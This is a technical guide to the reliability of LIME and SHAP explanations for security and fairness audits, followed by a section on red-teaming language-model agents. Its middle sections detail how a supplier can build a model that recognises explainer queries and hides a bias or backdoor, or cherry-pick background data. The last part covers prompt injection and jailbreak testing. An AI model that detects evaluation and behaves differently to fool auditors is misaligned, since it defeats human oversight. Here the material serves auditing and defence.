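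Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22. The interventional version queries the model on impossible inputs. The conditional version avoids them, but it requires someone to model how all the features depend on one another, and it can give credit to a feature the model never uses. That credit can be useful to an auditor looking for hidden discrimination, who may want to know that a postcode stands in for ethnicity.

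*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third version, which uses knowledge of how features cause one another. The threat model can guide which version to use. The interventional version suits the forged payslip from the TreeSHAP example. The causal version is designed for real changes that affect other features, such as taking a better-paid job, which may also change someone's address and spending.

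### When explanation methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree in some way.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, using measures based on what the data scientists cared about. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only the shared features that have the same position in both lists, and sign agreement counts only the shared features that have the same sign. Rank correlation compares the order of all the features.

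- **Tables:** for a neural network that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple defendants.
- **Text:** for a classifier of news articles, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words.
- **Images:** LIME and KernelSHAP agreed well, with a feature agreement of 0.95 and a rank correlation of 0.90.

Sampling noise probably doesn't account for much of this, because Krishna and colleagues used either enough samples for the explanations to settle or far more than earlier work recommended. The high agreement on images is encouraging, but LIME and KernelSHAP worked on the same patches, so badly chosen patches can make both methods wrong in the same way.

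Two correct explanations can also disagree. In the three-feature model, LIME's slopes are exactly 2, −1 and 0.5, and SHAP's attributions with the new background are exactly 0, 0.3 and 0.2. LIME's top two features are a and b, and SHAP's are b and c. Feature agreement is 0.5, rank agreement and sign agreement are 0, and the rank correlation is −0.5.

Practitioners rarely have a good way to choose between explanation methods. In 86% of responses to a user study by Krishna and colleagues, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explainers agree about them. That may help a developer, but an assessor has to test the model the client already has. Two explainers can also agree and both be wrong.

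### What the impossibility results prove

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP can do no better than guessing at some questions a tester is likely to ask, such as whether the output would rise or fall if a feature increased slightly, or whether the output depends on the feature at all near this input.

The theorem covers any method that is complete and linear. Completeness is another name for the local accuracy that SHAP guarantees. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

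If a model has only one feature, completeness requires that feature's attribution to equal the model's output minus its average output over the background data. Suppose two such models output 0.5 at the input and average 0.3 over background data that lies some distance away. The feature gets an attribution of 0.2 in both models. But near the input, one model's output rises as the feature increases and the other's falls, and a tester can't tell from the attribution which model is which.

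In general, take any rule that uses only the attribution to choose between two kinds of local behaviour. Bilodeau and colleagues show that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity and specificity are the lowest probabilities of recognising each kind of behaviour, across all the models that have it. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

The theorem assumes that the background includes values outside the neighbourhood in question, which it nearly always does, and that the model comes from a family flexible enough to behave in any way near the input and vary freely elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks meet the second condition, but linear models don't. Because the theorem concerns the worst case, it rules out a guarantee that SHAP will work but doesn't prove that SHAP fails on the particular network an assessor is testing.

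Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested trained networks, on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, which makes sense because the questions were about behaviour near the input. On images, no method did much better than guessing.

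These results may not carry over fully to everyday use. The image tests covered single pixels, whereas an assessor usually asks about patches. The tests also used a version of LIME that drew its altered copies close to the input, which the LIME package does not do by default for tables, so a default LIME explanation might not do as well.

Bilodeau and colleagues propose querying the model directly. Suppose the output never changes by more than the input does, and the assessor wants to know whether changing one feature by up to 0.05 can ever move the output by 0.01. Any bump in the output that high must be at least 0.02 wide, or 40% of the range, unless the end of the range cuts it off. Each random query then has at least a 40% chance of landing on the bump, and five queries have at least a 92% chance of finding it. The number of queries needed grows quickly when features have to change together.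 For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000.

### Shapley values and logical relevance

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) objects to Shapley values even when they are computed exactly. It calls a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction regardless of the other features.

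One of their examples can be read as a fraud detector with three yes-or-no features. If a payment is domestic (feature 1), the output equals feature 2, and if it is foreign, the output equals feature 3. For the domestic payment (1, 0, 1), the output is 0. The first two features guarantee that output, so feature 3 is irrelevant. But if every combination of inputs is equally likely, the Shapley values for features 1, 2 and 3 are −0.25, −0.375 and +0.125, so the irrelevant feature still gets a nonzero value.

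The 0.125 comes entirely from orderings that add feature 3 before feature 1, when SHAP still treats the payment as possibly foreign. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that misleading values generally arise this way, because Shapley values count some sets of features that should not matter. In worse cases, a relevant feature gets a value of zero or an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables.

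*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects the defence that attribution and relevance are different measures that need not match, arguing that Shapley values would still mislead human decision-makers. It also points out that earlier work justified Shapley values partly by claiming that a feature with no influence gets a value of zero.

The defence is partly right for a security test. Changing the payment from domestic to foreign flips the output to 1 only because feature 3 is 1, so an attacker has reason to care about feature 3 even though it is irrelevant in Huang and Marques-Silva's sense. Relevance is therefore no better than attribution as a measure of vulnerability.

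Huang and Marques-Silva also report that the SHAP package almost never ranked features in the same order as exact Shapley values. Their exact values assume that all inputs are equally likely, so SHAP could differ because it used other background data. However, *Extending XReason* also found a gap between SHAP and formal methods on network traffic, so such gaps are not limited to small logical functions.

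### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

A well-known demonstration of LIME showed that a network recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Finding a shortcut this way may depend on knowing what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image classifiers to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and checked whether explanations exposed these shortcuts. To confirm that a model had learned a shortcut, they added it to images from other classes and required the model's prediction to switch to the shortcut's class for more than 85% of them.

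The researchers could use the attribution methods to detect the tag and the stripes when they knew about these shortcuts and explained images that contained them. The methods were less effective for the blur. When the researchers explained only images without the shortcut, as someone unaware of it might, the explanations did not conclusively distinguish a model that relied on it from a normal one. Some explanations also indicated a shortcut that the model had not learned.

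Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge whether a dog breed classifier was fit to use. Without a warning about possible shortcuts, nobody reliably found them with any of the explanations. Even with a warning, only a method that tests for concepts chosen in advance seemed to help, and only when the shortcut was visible.

They did not test LIME or SHAP. The attribution methods they tested all used gradients, so the results may not carry over exactly, but LIME and SHAP can't highlight a tag that is missing from the image either. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, however, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare how well different types of explainer do this. An assessor is more likely to find a shortcut by explaining inputs from every source the client uses, including each hospital, camera or app store,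 so that a shortcut tied to one source appears in at least some of them.

### Checking an explanation

*When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* lists three things to vary when testing an explanation: the input, the model and the explainer's settings. The settings are the easiest place to start. This sketch separates sampling noise from the effect of the background rows, using a function `suspicion` that returns a detector's score for the malicious class:

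```python
from itertools import combinations

rng = np.random.default_rng(0)

def top_five(rows, seed):
    np.random.seed(seed)
    explainer = shap.KernelExplainer(suspicion, rows)
    values = explainer.shap_values(x, nsamples=2000)
    return set(np.argsort(-np.abs(values))[:5])

def overlap(runs):
    return np.mean([len(p & q) / 5 for p, q in combinations(runs, 2)])

def new_rows():
    return background[rng.choice(len, 100, replace=False)]

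fixed = new_rows()
print("new seeds:", overlap([top_five(fixed, s) for s in range(10)]))
print("new seeds and rows:", overlap([top_five(new_rows(), s) for s in range(10)]))
```

If the first figure is 0.6, the explanation needs more samples. If the first is 0.95 and the second is 0.6, the result depends on which 100 rows the assessor drew, and a larger background should help. The assessor should also try deliberately different backgrounds, such as only harmless files, and report any feature whose rank changes a lot. The sketch makes up to 4 million predictions, so the assessor should use fewer runs if the model is slow.

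The next step is to run LIME on the same input and compare its top features with SHAP's. If the two methods disagree, the assessor can find out which feature is the better target by changing each disputed feature and querying the model. Suppose LIME ranks a network flow's packet rate first and SHAP ranks its port number first. If changing the rate within the attacker's limits lowers the model's score from 0.93 to 0.41, and changing the port lowers it only to 0.90, the rate is the better target.

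The previous section's swap test is worth running on the top features even when the methods agree. A tester can also retrain the model without those features, but this tests a new model that may have learned to use other features instead.

For the last check, the assessor replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, or retrains a forest on shuffled labels, and explains the same inputs again. The explanations should look very different. If LIME highlights five patches for each network and four are the same, those four probably stand out because of how LIME divides and hides parts of the image, or because they are bright or high in contrast. The assessor shouldn't report them as something the network learned.

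## Models built to deceive LIME and SHAP

The checks in the previous section assume that a model treats altered inputs much as it treats real ones. A supplier who expects an assessment can deliberately break that assumption, for example a lender hiding that its model uses race or a software firm hiding a backdoor. LIME and SHAP send inputs that real users rarely send, so the supplier can build a model that recognizes those inputs and behaves well only on them.

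### A model that recognises the explainer

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built such a model from a biased classifier f, an innocent classifier ψ and a recogniser that chooses between them:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real record, and ψ(x) otherwise

To train the recogniser, they altered real records as LIME or SHAP would and fitted a random forest of 100 trees to tell the altered records from the originals. For LIME, they added random noise to every column. The noise is easy to spot because a column that holds only 0 or 1 in the original data may now hold 0.37. For SHAP, they replaced the values in some columns with values from the background data.

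| Data | Records | Biased rule uses | Innocent rule uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (risk of reoffending) | 6,172 defendants | Race | One or two random columns |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 US communities | Share of white residents | One or two random columns |
| German Credit | 1,000 loan applicants | Gender | Loan rate as a share of income |

The biased rules used nothing else. On COMPAS, the rule predicted high risk for every African-American defendant and low risk for everyone else.

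LIME and SHAP both identified the sensitive feature as the most important one when they explained the biased rule alone. This table shows what happened on held-out records after Slack and colleagues added the disguise:

| Data and innocent rule | LIME ranked an innocent feature first | SHAP no longer ranked the sensitive feature first |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, one random column | 100% | 84% |
| COMPAS, two random columns | Nearly all | 67% |
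| Communities and Crime, one random column | 100% | 100% |
| Communities and Crime, two random columns | Nearly all | 71% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% |

LIME ranked the sensitive feature in the remaining top-three places about as often as any irrelevant column. For one defendant, LIME's coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0, and the random column got 0.42 instead. According to the paper's introduction, neither method flagged the sensitive feature for any test record, but in the paper's own results SHAP still ranked race first for 16% of COMPAS records with one random column and 33% with two.

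The supplier also had to give up some of the bias to fool SHAP. The models built against LIME gave the biased rule's answer on every held-out record. Those built against SHAP did so on 91% of records for COMPAS, 80% for German Credit and 75% for Communities and Crime. The review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) calls the loss of accuracy minimal, which is reasonable for LIME but not for SHAP.

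### Why LIME was easier to fool

LIME's altered records are easier to recognise than SHAP's because LIME changes every column, while SHAP keeps some of the real values. In *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2022) rebuilt the attack and measured the recogniser's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on real records and on altered ones. It was 99% for LIME and 71% to 85% for SHAP.

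SHAP's local accuracy also makes deception harder. Suppose a model has seven columns, including race and one random column. The biased rule gives a defendant 1, the innocent rule would give him 0, and both rules average 0.5 over the background. If the recogniser catches every altered copy, LIME fits its surrogate almost entirely to the innocent rule's answers, so race gets about zero. SHAP's attributions, however, must add up to the defendant's score minus the average, which is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The innocent rule's answers account for −0.5, all of it from the random column. SHAP divides the remaining 1 equally among the seven columns, so race gets 0.14, the same as each of the five irrelevant columns, and the random column gets −0.36. Race is still hard to pick out, but every copy the recogniser misses can raise race's share.

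Slack and colleagues varied the recogniser's quality on COMPAS, measured by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed detections and false alarms. LIME continued to expose race until the score reached about 0.8, then failed abruptly. SHAP began to miss race at about 0.45, but only a very accurate recogniser hid it completely. LIME was therefore more resistant to a poor recogniser, but a supplier can easily train a good one.

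Changing the explainer's settings did not help much. The attack worked equally well with other LIME kernel widths and with 5 or 15 SHAP background clusters instead of 10, and a background of zeros made SHAP easier to fool. Switching explainers helped, because models built against LIME did not fool SHAP, but a supplier could presumably fool both by training a recogniser on both kinds of altered record. Slack and colleagues also ran LIME without discretisation, which is on by default for tables, so the default settings might do somewhat better or worse.

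### Deception that leaves the model alone

A supplier who provides SHAP's background data can partly hide a bias without changing the model. Suppose a lender's model scores part-time women 0.4 and all other applicants 0.8. A part-time woman then scores 0.4 less than any man. SHAP attributes the whole difference to sex if it compares her with a part-time man, but splits it equally between sex and working hours if it compares her with a full-time man. If half the men work part-time, a representative background of men gives sex an attribution of −0.3, while a background of only full-time men gives it −0.2. All the men score 0.8, so comparing the model's outputs on the two backgrounds would not expose the biased selection.

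Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues automated this kind of selection in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2022). In their scenario, the auditor has the model's outputs for every record in the company's data, divided by group, and wants to know whether the sensitive feature explains the gap between the groups. The company supplies a sample of complete records from each group. It gives some background records a higher chance of selection, choosing the weights to shrink the sensitive feature's attribution while keeping the distribution of outputs close to the original.

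With 200 records per sample, the attack cut the sensitive feature's attribution by a median of about 90% on COMPAS and a bank's marketing data, and about 50% on the Adult dataset and the Communities and Crime dataset. The auditor used two statistical tests, Kolmogorov-Smirnov and Wald, to compare the model's outputs on the sample with its outputs on the full data. The tests raised false alarms on honest samples at most 5% of the time, as intended, but consistently failed to detect the fraud. The company could run the same tests in advance and reject any weighting that the tests would detect too often.

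The auditor's tests compared only outputs, so they could miss differences in the features. An auditor who can see the features should compare those too, and in the lender's case would notice that part-time men were missing. A better precaution is for the auditor to choose the records. The company can number its records and give the auditor a hash of the file. The auditor then draws row numbers at random and requests those rows. This prevents the company from cherry-picking records, though it can't show that the file is genuine.

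A supplier can also reshuffle a model's scores before the auditor sees them. In *The Unseen Hand*, Khan and Khan (2026) rank people by score and repeatedly swap the scores of people from different groups who are close in the ranking. They report that this brought SHAP's attribution for gender to effectively zero on a diabetes dataset of 520 patients. On German Credit, the gap between men's and women's rates of favourable predictions grew in five of six settings, contrary to their claim that the swaps also push fairness measures towards ideal values.

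A person's shuffled score depends on who else is in the batch, so the auditor can send the same record in several batches and check whether its score changes. *Fooling SHAP with Output Shuffling Attacks* (2024), which describes earlier attacks of this kind, also suggests that consistency checks could expose them.

### More realistic altered records

If the recogniser can't distinguish altered records from real ones, the disguise fails. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021), in *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, replaced the perturbations in LIME and SHAP with records from generators that learn how the columns of the training data are related. They gave the attacker's recogniser the same generators, which is a harder test than using an unprepared attacker.

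The generator based on random forests made LIME considerably more robust on COMPAS and German Credit, but not on Communities and Crime. Many of that dataset's 100 columns are population shares that must add up to 1. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja think the generators missed such rules but the recogniser learned them. The improved SHAP was less robust than the improved LIME because mixing generated values with real ones can still produce an implausible record. IME, another method that estimates Shapley values, was already fairly robust with its ordinary sampling.

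The improved LIME also gave considerably different explanations from the original on models that weren't built to deceive, so an assessor can't treat it as the same method with better security. The difference was negligible for SHAP.

The conditional version of SHAP offers another defence. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) reports a test in which the interventional version gave sex an attribution of zero in a disguised model, while the conditional version explained the disguised and original models similarly. But *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) shows that a supplier can manipulate conditional values too, by changing the model where real records are rare. Sampling these values accurately can also take 10 to 100 times as many queries.

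In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023), Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics keep the interventional version but discard unrealistic records. If SHAP creates 100 mixed records and a classifier accepts 30 as realistic, only those 30 count towards the average. The auditor needs their own classifier for this, and the supplier can still exploit any altered record that the auditor's classifier accepts but the supplier's detects. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) also lists a defence that fills absent columns with "knockoffs", artificial values that preserve the relationships between columns.

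### Catching the switch

Carmichael and Scheirer look for the change in behaviour itself. The auditor needs a set of real records and the model's answers to them, but not its confidence scores. For each altered record, the auditor finds the nearest real records and computes

normality = d_other / (d_other + d_same)

where d_same is the typical distance to neighbours that got the same answer as the altered record, and d_other is the distance to those that got a different one. If the distances are 1 and 3, normality is 0.75. If they are 3 and 1, it is 0.25, because the model has answered unlike it did for the closest real records.

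The auditor then measures how much less normal the model's answers are on altered records than on real ones. Carmichael and Scheirer tested three honest models and five deceptive ones with each explainer:

| Explainer | Difference for honest models | Difference for deceptive models |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.07 to 0.11 | 0.12 to 0.30 |
| SHAP | −0.05 to 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.25 |

A threshold between the two ranges separates the models perfectly, but for LIME the gap is only 0.01. An auditor has to set the threshold before knowing which models are honest, and an honest model trained on other data could easily exceed 0.12. The wider gap for SHAP leaves more room for error. These tests also used the attack as Slack and colleagues designed it, so they don't show how well the check would work against a supplier who had prepared for it.

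The same method can repair an explanation by discarding suspicious altered records and drawing new ones. On COMPAS, this made race one of the leading features again.

### SHLIME

In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) multiply each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value, hoping to combine LIME's resistance to poor recognisers with SHAP's more gradual failure. They tested only on COMPAS, where the combination's explanation accuracy, by their measure, stayed above 0.8 until the recogniser's F1 score reached about 0.75, then declined gradually.

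Multiplying LIME and SHAP values is a risky way to combine them, because the product is zero if either value is zero. In the example from Slack and colleagues, LIME's coefficient for race fell to 0, so the product would be 0 however much SHAP attributed to race. Two negative values also give a positive product, which hides the direction of the effect. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not build a recogniser against SHLIME, so how well it resists a supplier who has prepared for it is unknown. Reporting the LIME and SHAP results separately keeps any disagreement visible.

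### What each level of access allows

An auditor with some real records can often avoid the recogniser by not altering anything. This sketch pairs each person in one group with the most similar person in the other and compares the model's scores. It assumes that the columns are on comparable scales:

```python
from sklearn.neighbors import NearestNeighbors

others = [i for i in range(x_real.shape[1]) if i != sensitive]
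group_0 = x_real[x_real[:, sensitive] == 0]
group_1 = x_real[x_real[:, sensitive] == 1]

finder = NearestNeighbors(n_neighbors=1).fit(group_1[:, others])
match = finder.kneighbors(group_0[:, others], return_distance=False)[:, 0]
gap = predict(group_1[match]) - predict(group_0)
print("average gap between matched pairs:", gap.mean())
```

The COMPAS model that fooled LIME on every record would show a gap of 1, the largest possible, because it applied the biased rule to all the real records in the test. With subtler models, imperfectly matched pairs can create or hide a gap, so the auditor should check how similar the pairs are.

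| Access | What the auditor can establish | What the supplier can still hide |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only, with records from the supplier | Whether answers are consistent, and how the model treats those records | A recogniser, or a cherry-picked background |
| Queries, with records and background that the auditor chose | Outcomes by group, gaps between matched pairs, and signs of a switch on altered records | Behaviour on kinds of record missing from the auditor's sample |
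| Weights, code and training data | Whether the code contains a second model or a recogniser, and how the model behaves after retraining | Deception spread through the weights of a single network |

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* cites a 2022 result that a supplier can disguise an unfair model even when its predictions are public, as long as the auditor relies on explanations instead of inspecting the model. That result depends on particular constructions, so it doesn't rule out all audits that query the model. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja want the law to give inspectors access to the training data of sensitive models, partly because good data generators depend on it.

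Even with access to the weights, an auditor may miss the deception. The model by Slack and colleagues has a visible switch between two classifiers, but a supplier could train a single network to imitate both the classifiers and the switch. At every level of access, the auditor also has to confirm that the model under test is the one in service. An easy first check is to send some real records through an ordinary customer account and compare the answers with those of the model under test.

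The same precautions apply to backdoors, although these experiments concerned bias in tabular data. LIME's grey patches make an altered photo easy to recognise, so the marketplace's supplier could train the network to ignore a yellow sticker whenever grey patches are present, and the explanation would miss the trigger. Pasting the sticker onto otherwise unaltered photos, as in the earlier backdoor test, avoids this problem.

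### Evidence outside experiments

The supplier in the paper by Slack and colleagues is hypothetical. That team, Laberge and colleagues, and Carmichael and Scheirer all built their own deceptive models or samples from public data, and none of them documents a company that fooled LIME or SHAP in a real audit. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja offer only an analogy, the Dieselgate scandal, in which Volkswagen cars detected official emissions tests and polluted less during them. Dieselgate shows that a large company was willing to build a product that detected tests, but not how often AI suppliers do the same. A lack of known cases wouldn't show that the practice is rare, because an auditor who is successfully deceived sees a harmless-looking explanation and has no obvious reason to investigate.

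## Language models and agents

Suppose the marketplace adds an assistant built on a large language model, a network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It answers buyers' questions, reads listings and can issue refunds through a connected payment tool, which makes it an agent. ART's evasion attacks are poorly suited to this assistant.

Robust accuracy requires a correct label for each input, but the assistant could give thousands of acceptable replies to "Where is my parcel?". Bad replies also differ greatly in how much harm they do. There is no obvious perturbation budget either, because a pixel value can move slightly, from 0.50 to 0.53, while text has no equivalent small step from "refund" to "return". PGD can shift a token's embedding, the list of numbers the model uses to represent it, but the result usually matches no token that an attacker could type. Counting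 changed words doesn't solve the problem, because adding the single word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

The assistant may also give different answers to the same message, because language models usually draw each token at random from the likely ones. If a message triggers a wrongful refund 3% of the time, a single attempt will probably miss the problem, while 100 attempts have about a 95% chance of triggering it at least once.

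The harm may be in what the assistant does rather than what it writes. It could write a polite refusal and issue the refund anyway. The instruction to issue the refund might come from a listing the assistant reads rather than from the buyer, which is known as prompt injection. The assessor should therefore connect the assistant to a copy of the payment system that holds no real money, and count refunds in the log.

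### What ART offers for text

None of the evasion attacks on the front page of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox documentation targets text. The library includes a backdoor attack on a "generative model", but the documentation describes the training data as images.

Version 1.16.0 of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox added an estimator for models from Hugging Face, a site where people share models, according to the release notes. Although Hugging Face hosts many language models, the toolbox's notebook for the estimator covers models that "act over images" and describes the feature as still developing.

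Ahmed, in *Hugging Face Language Models Implementation*, proposed a wrapper for language models around January 2024. It could run a model but didn't support training or loss gradients, so PGD would have had no gradient to follow. The proposal targeted version 1.18.0, but NewReleases' notes for *ART 1.18.0*, *ART 1.19.0* and 1.20.0 don't list it. An IBM manager told VentureBeat that ART would soon support CLIP, a model that handles images and text together, but the notes for versions 1.17.0 to 1.20.0 don't mention it. Experimental code can appear without a note, so it is worth checking the installed package before ruling this out.

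### Components that ART can still test

If the assistant accepts photos, an image encoder first turns each photo into numbers for the language model. PGD works as usual here because changes to the pixels can be kept within a budget. In ART's notebook, PGD with a budget of 8/255 cut a vision transformer's accuracy on 100 CIFAR-10 images from 98% to 1%. After adversarial training, meaning training on attacked images, accuracy was 88% without an attack and 43% with one, give or take 10 points because the sample was small. These models were classifiers, so the assessor would still have to check whether an altered photo changes the assistant's reply or triggers a refund.

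Many assistants have a filter that blocks harmful prompts or replies. A filter is a classifier, so its robust accuracy can be measured. However, messages are text, and BlackBoxClassifier takes arrays of numbers, according to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox documentation. A separate library, TextAttack, changes the words directly. In Packt's *NLP evasion attacks with BERT using TextAttack*, replacing one word changed the classifier's rating of a film review from 99% positive to 97% negative. The new sentence, "I really rained the new movie that came out last month", is not a negative review, but it is no longer clearly positive either, so someone has to read such examples before counting them as successful attacks.

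ART is more useful for a filter that works on embeddings of whole messages. Suppose a linear filter scores a message 0.6 above its blocking threshold, and its weights have an l2 norm of 2. The message's embedding is then 0.6/2 = 0.3 from the boundary. A rewording that moves the embedding less than that can't get past the filter, but one that moves it further might. An attack on the embeddings can show which messages are closest to the boundary, but not whether any rewording would get them past it. The assessor can test that by rewording those messages and sending them to the real filter.

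ART's poisoning detectors also suit the filter's training data, because that data has labels such as "harmful" and "harmless". One of these detectors, activation clustering, worked well on film reviews in its original tests. Data for fine-tuning the assistant (training an existing model further on the client's examples) usually has no such labels. The assessor could group the examples by topic instead, but the detectors' published accuracy would no longer apply.

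### What garak and PyRIT test

Testers usually examine the assistant as a whole with tools that send it prompts and check the replies. *garak* (2024) describes such a tool, modelled on Nmap, which sends packets across a network and analyses the responses. In garak, a probe supplies prompts, a generator passes them to the system under test, and a detector checks the replies for a particular kind of failure. garak can test any dialogue system, even one without a language model.

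PyRIT, Microsoft's Python Risk Identification Toolkit, is more of a kit for building tests. According to *PyRIT* (2024), Microsoft's red team, which plays the attacker, had used it in more than 100 operations, including tests of the Copilot products and the Phi-3 models. Testers use it to investigate new risks, run benchmarks and look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) adds that testing at scale helps a team account for varying outputs and estimate how likely a failure is.

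The usual result is a failure rate, and its accuracy depends on the detector. Suppose 20 of 1,000 replies are harmful. A detector that catches 18 of them and wrongly flags 10 harmless replies gives a rate of 2.8% instead of 2%. The assessor should read a sample of the replies, including some that the detector did not flag.

A measured failure rate of zero also needs an upper confidence limit. If 300 independent attempts produce no failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. An attacker who can retry a prompt that works 1% of the time has about a 95% chance of succeeding within 300 tries.

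That limit applies only to the prompts in the test. A fixed set of probes doesn't adapt to the defence, so a developer can tune the defence until it blocks every published probe. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypassed defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. A clean scan is therefore a reasonable minimum, but a client who claims to have a working defence also needs testers who design attacks against it.

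### Explaining a generated reply

LIME and SHAP explain numerical outputs, so an assessor who wants to know which part of a prompt led to a reply must first convert the reply to a number. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, call the function that does this a scalarizer. It might measure how similar the reply to a changed prompt is to the original reply, or how probable the original reply is given the changed prompt. The features are tokens, sentences or whole documents in the prompt, and the assessor usually changes the prompt by deleting some of them, as LIME does with words.

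The choice of score matters a great deal. "The refund is approved" and "The refund is not approved" have a cosine similarity of 0.89 if the score only counts words, so a sentence that reversed the decision would look unimportant. For an agent, the share of runs in which it takes the action is often a better score. This sketch deletes one sentence at a time and measures the fall in that share, using a function `issues_refund` that runs the assistant in the test system and checks the log:

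```python
def refund_rate(sentences, runs=20):
    prompt = " ".join(sentences)
    return np.mean([issues_refund(prompt) for _ in range(runs)])

full = refund_rate(sentences)
for i, sentence in enumerate(sentences):
    rest = sentences[:i] + sentences[i + 1:]
    print(round(full - refund_rate(rest), 2), sentence)
```

With 20 runs each, two rates near 50% can differ by about 0.3 through chance alone, so small differences mean little.

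Deleting one sentence at a time also misses duplicates. Suppose the assistant issues a refund only if the prompt contains a request and an order number, and the number appears in both the message and the receipt. Deleting either copy changes nothing. Shapley values handle this better because they also cover prompts with several parts missing:

| Part of the prompt | Delete one at a time | Shapley value | Equal weight for every subset |
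|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 1 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Number in the message | 0 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Number in the receipt | 0 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The last column, rescaled to add up to 1, relates to TokenSHAP (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024), one of the better-known adaptations. It generates replies to many shortened prompts and measures each reply's word similarity to the original reply. A token's score is the average similarity when the token is present minus the average when it is absent. If the sample covers every subset, including the empty prompt, this gives a Banzhaf value, which weights all subsets equally, whereas a Shapley value gives equal weight to every subset size. The two often agree roughly, as they do here, but TokenSHAP's scores don't automatically have the guarantees of Shapley values.

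Randomness weakens those guarantees further. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) point out in *llmSHAP* that the guarantees assume a deterministic model, and examine which of them hold in different implementations. If a sentence has no effect, but the replies with and without it happen to score 0.80 and 0.74, the sentence gets credit for a difference of 0.06 that came from chance. Storing one reply per subset and reusing it makes the arithmetic consistent, but a fresh run would store different replies.

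### The number of model calls

Computing exact Shapley values for a prompt of 20 segments requires a reply for each of the 2²⁰ subsets, about 1.05 million, which takes 24 days at two seconds per reply. Running every subset 20 times to average out the randomness would take more than a year. The sketch above needs 420 runs for 20 sentences, which take 14 minutes.

Sampling helps, though possibly less than it seems. Horovicz and Goldshmidt found that adding random subsets beat deleting single tokens only once the sample reached about 40% of all subsets. A 20-token prompt would need roughly 419,000 replies to reach that share. Longer prompts may need a smaller share, but the experiment doesn't establish that. The printed algorithm caps the sample at the number of tokens, so taken literally it only deletes one token at a time. This is presumably a misprint, since the experiment varied the sample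 size.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues make fewer model calls by starting with large segments and splitting only the important ones, using methods that need calls in proportion to the number of segments. For a prompt of 20 sentences with 20 words each, deleting every word in turn takes 400 altered prompts. Deleting each sentence in turn, then each word of the two most important sentences, takes 60. However, if the first round wrongly rates a sentence as unimportant, its words are never tested individually.

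*TracLLM* (2025) applies a similar search to long prompts, keeping the K highest-scoring groups of texts in each round until each group holds a single text. The search is proven to find the texts responsible for an output when there are at most K of them and either any one is enough to produce the output or all are necessary. An assessor could use this search to find which of several hundred listings contained an injected instruction, then delete that listing and run the assistant again.

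### How well these explanations hold up

The evidence for TokenSHAP is weak. Horovicz and Goldshmidt inserted random words into prompts and checked whether the method gave them less importance than the real words. The average difference was 0.033, compared with 0.019 when they asked a language model to rate the words and 0.017 for scores assigned at random. Random scores should show no difference on average, so 0.017, about half of TokenSHAP's result, suggests a lot of noise or some quirk of the measurement. A random word can also change the reply, and a good method should then give it a high score. Horovicz and Goldshmidt claim in the abstract that TokenSHAP is more faithful to the model's behaviour, but their only other experiment concerns sampling accuracy.

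MaxShapley is a method for search assistants that write an answer from several sources. *MaxShapley* (2025) reports that, on one dataset, KernelSHAP used four times as many tokens to reach the same correlation with full Shapley values. MaxShapley reduces computation by splitting the answer into key points and having a language model judge how well each source supports each point. These judgments measure support for the answer, but a source can support an answer that the assistant took from somewhere else.

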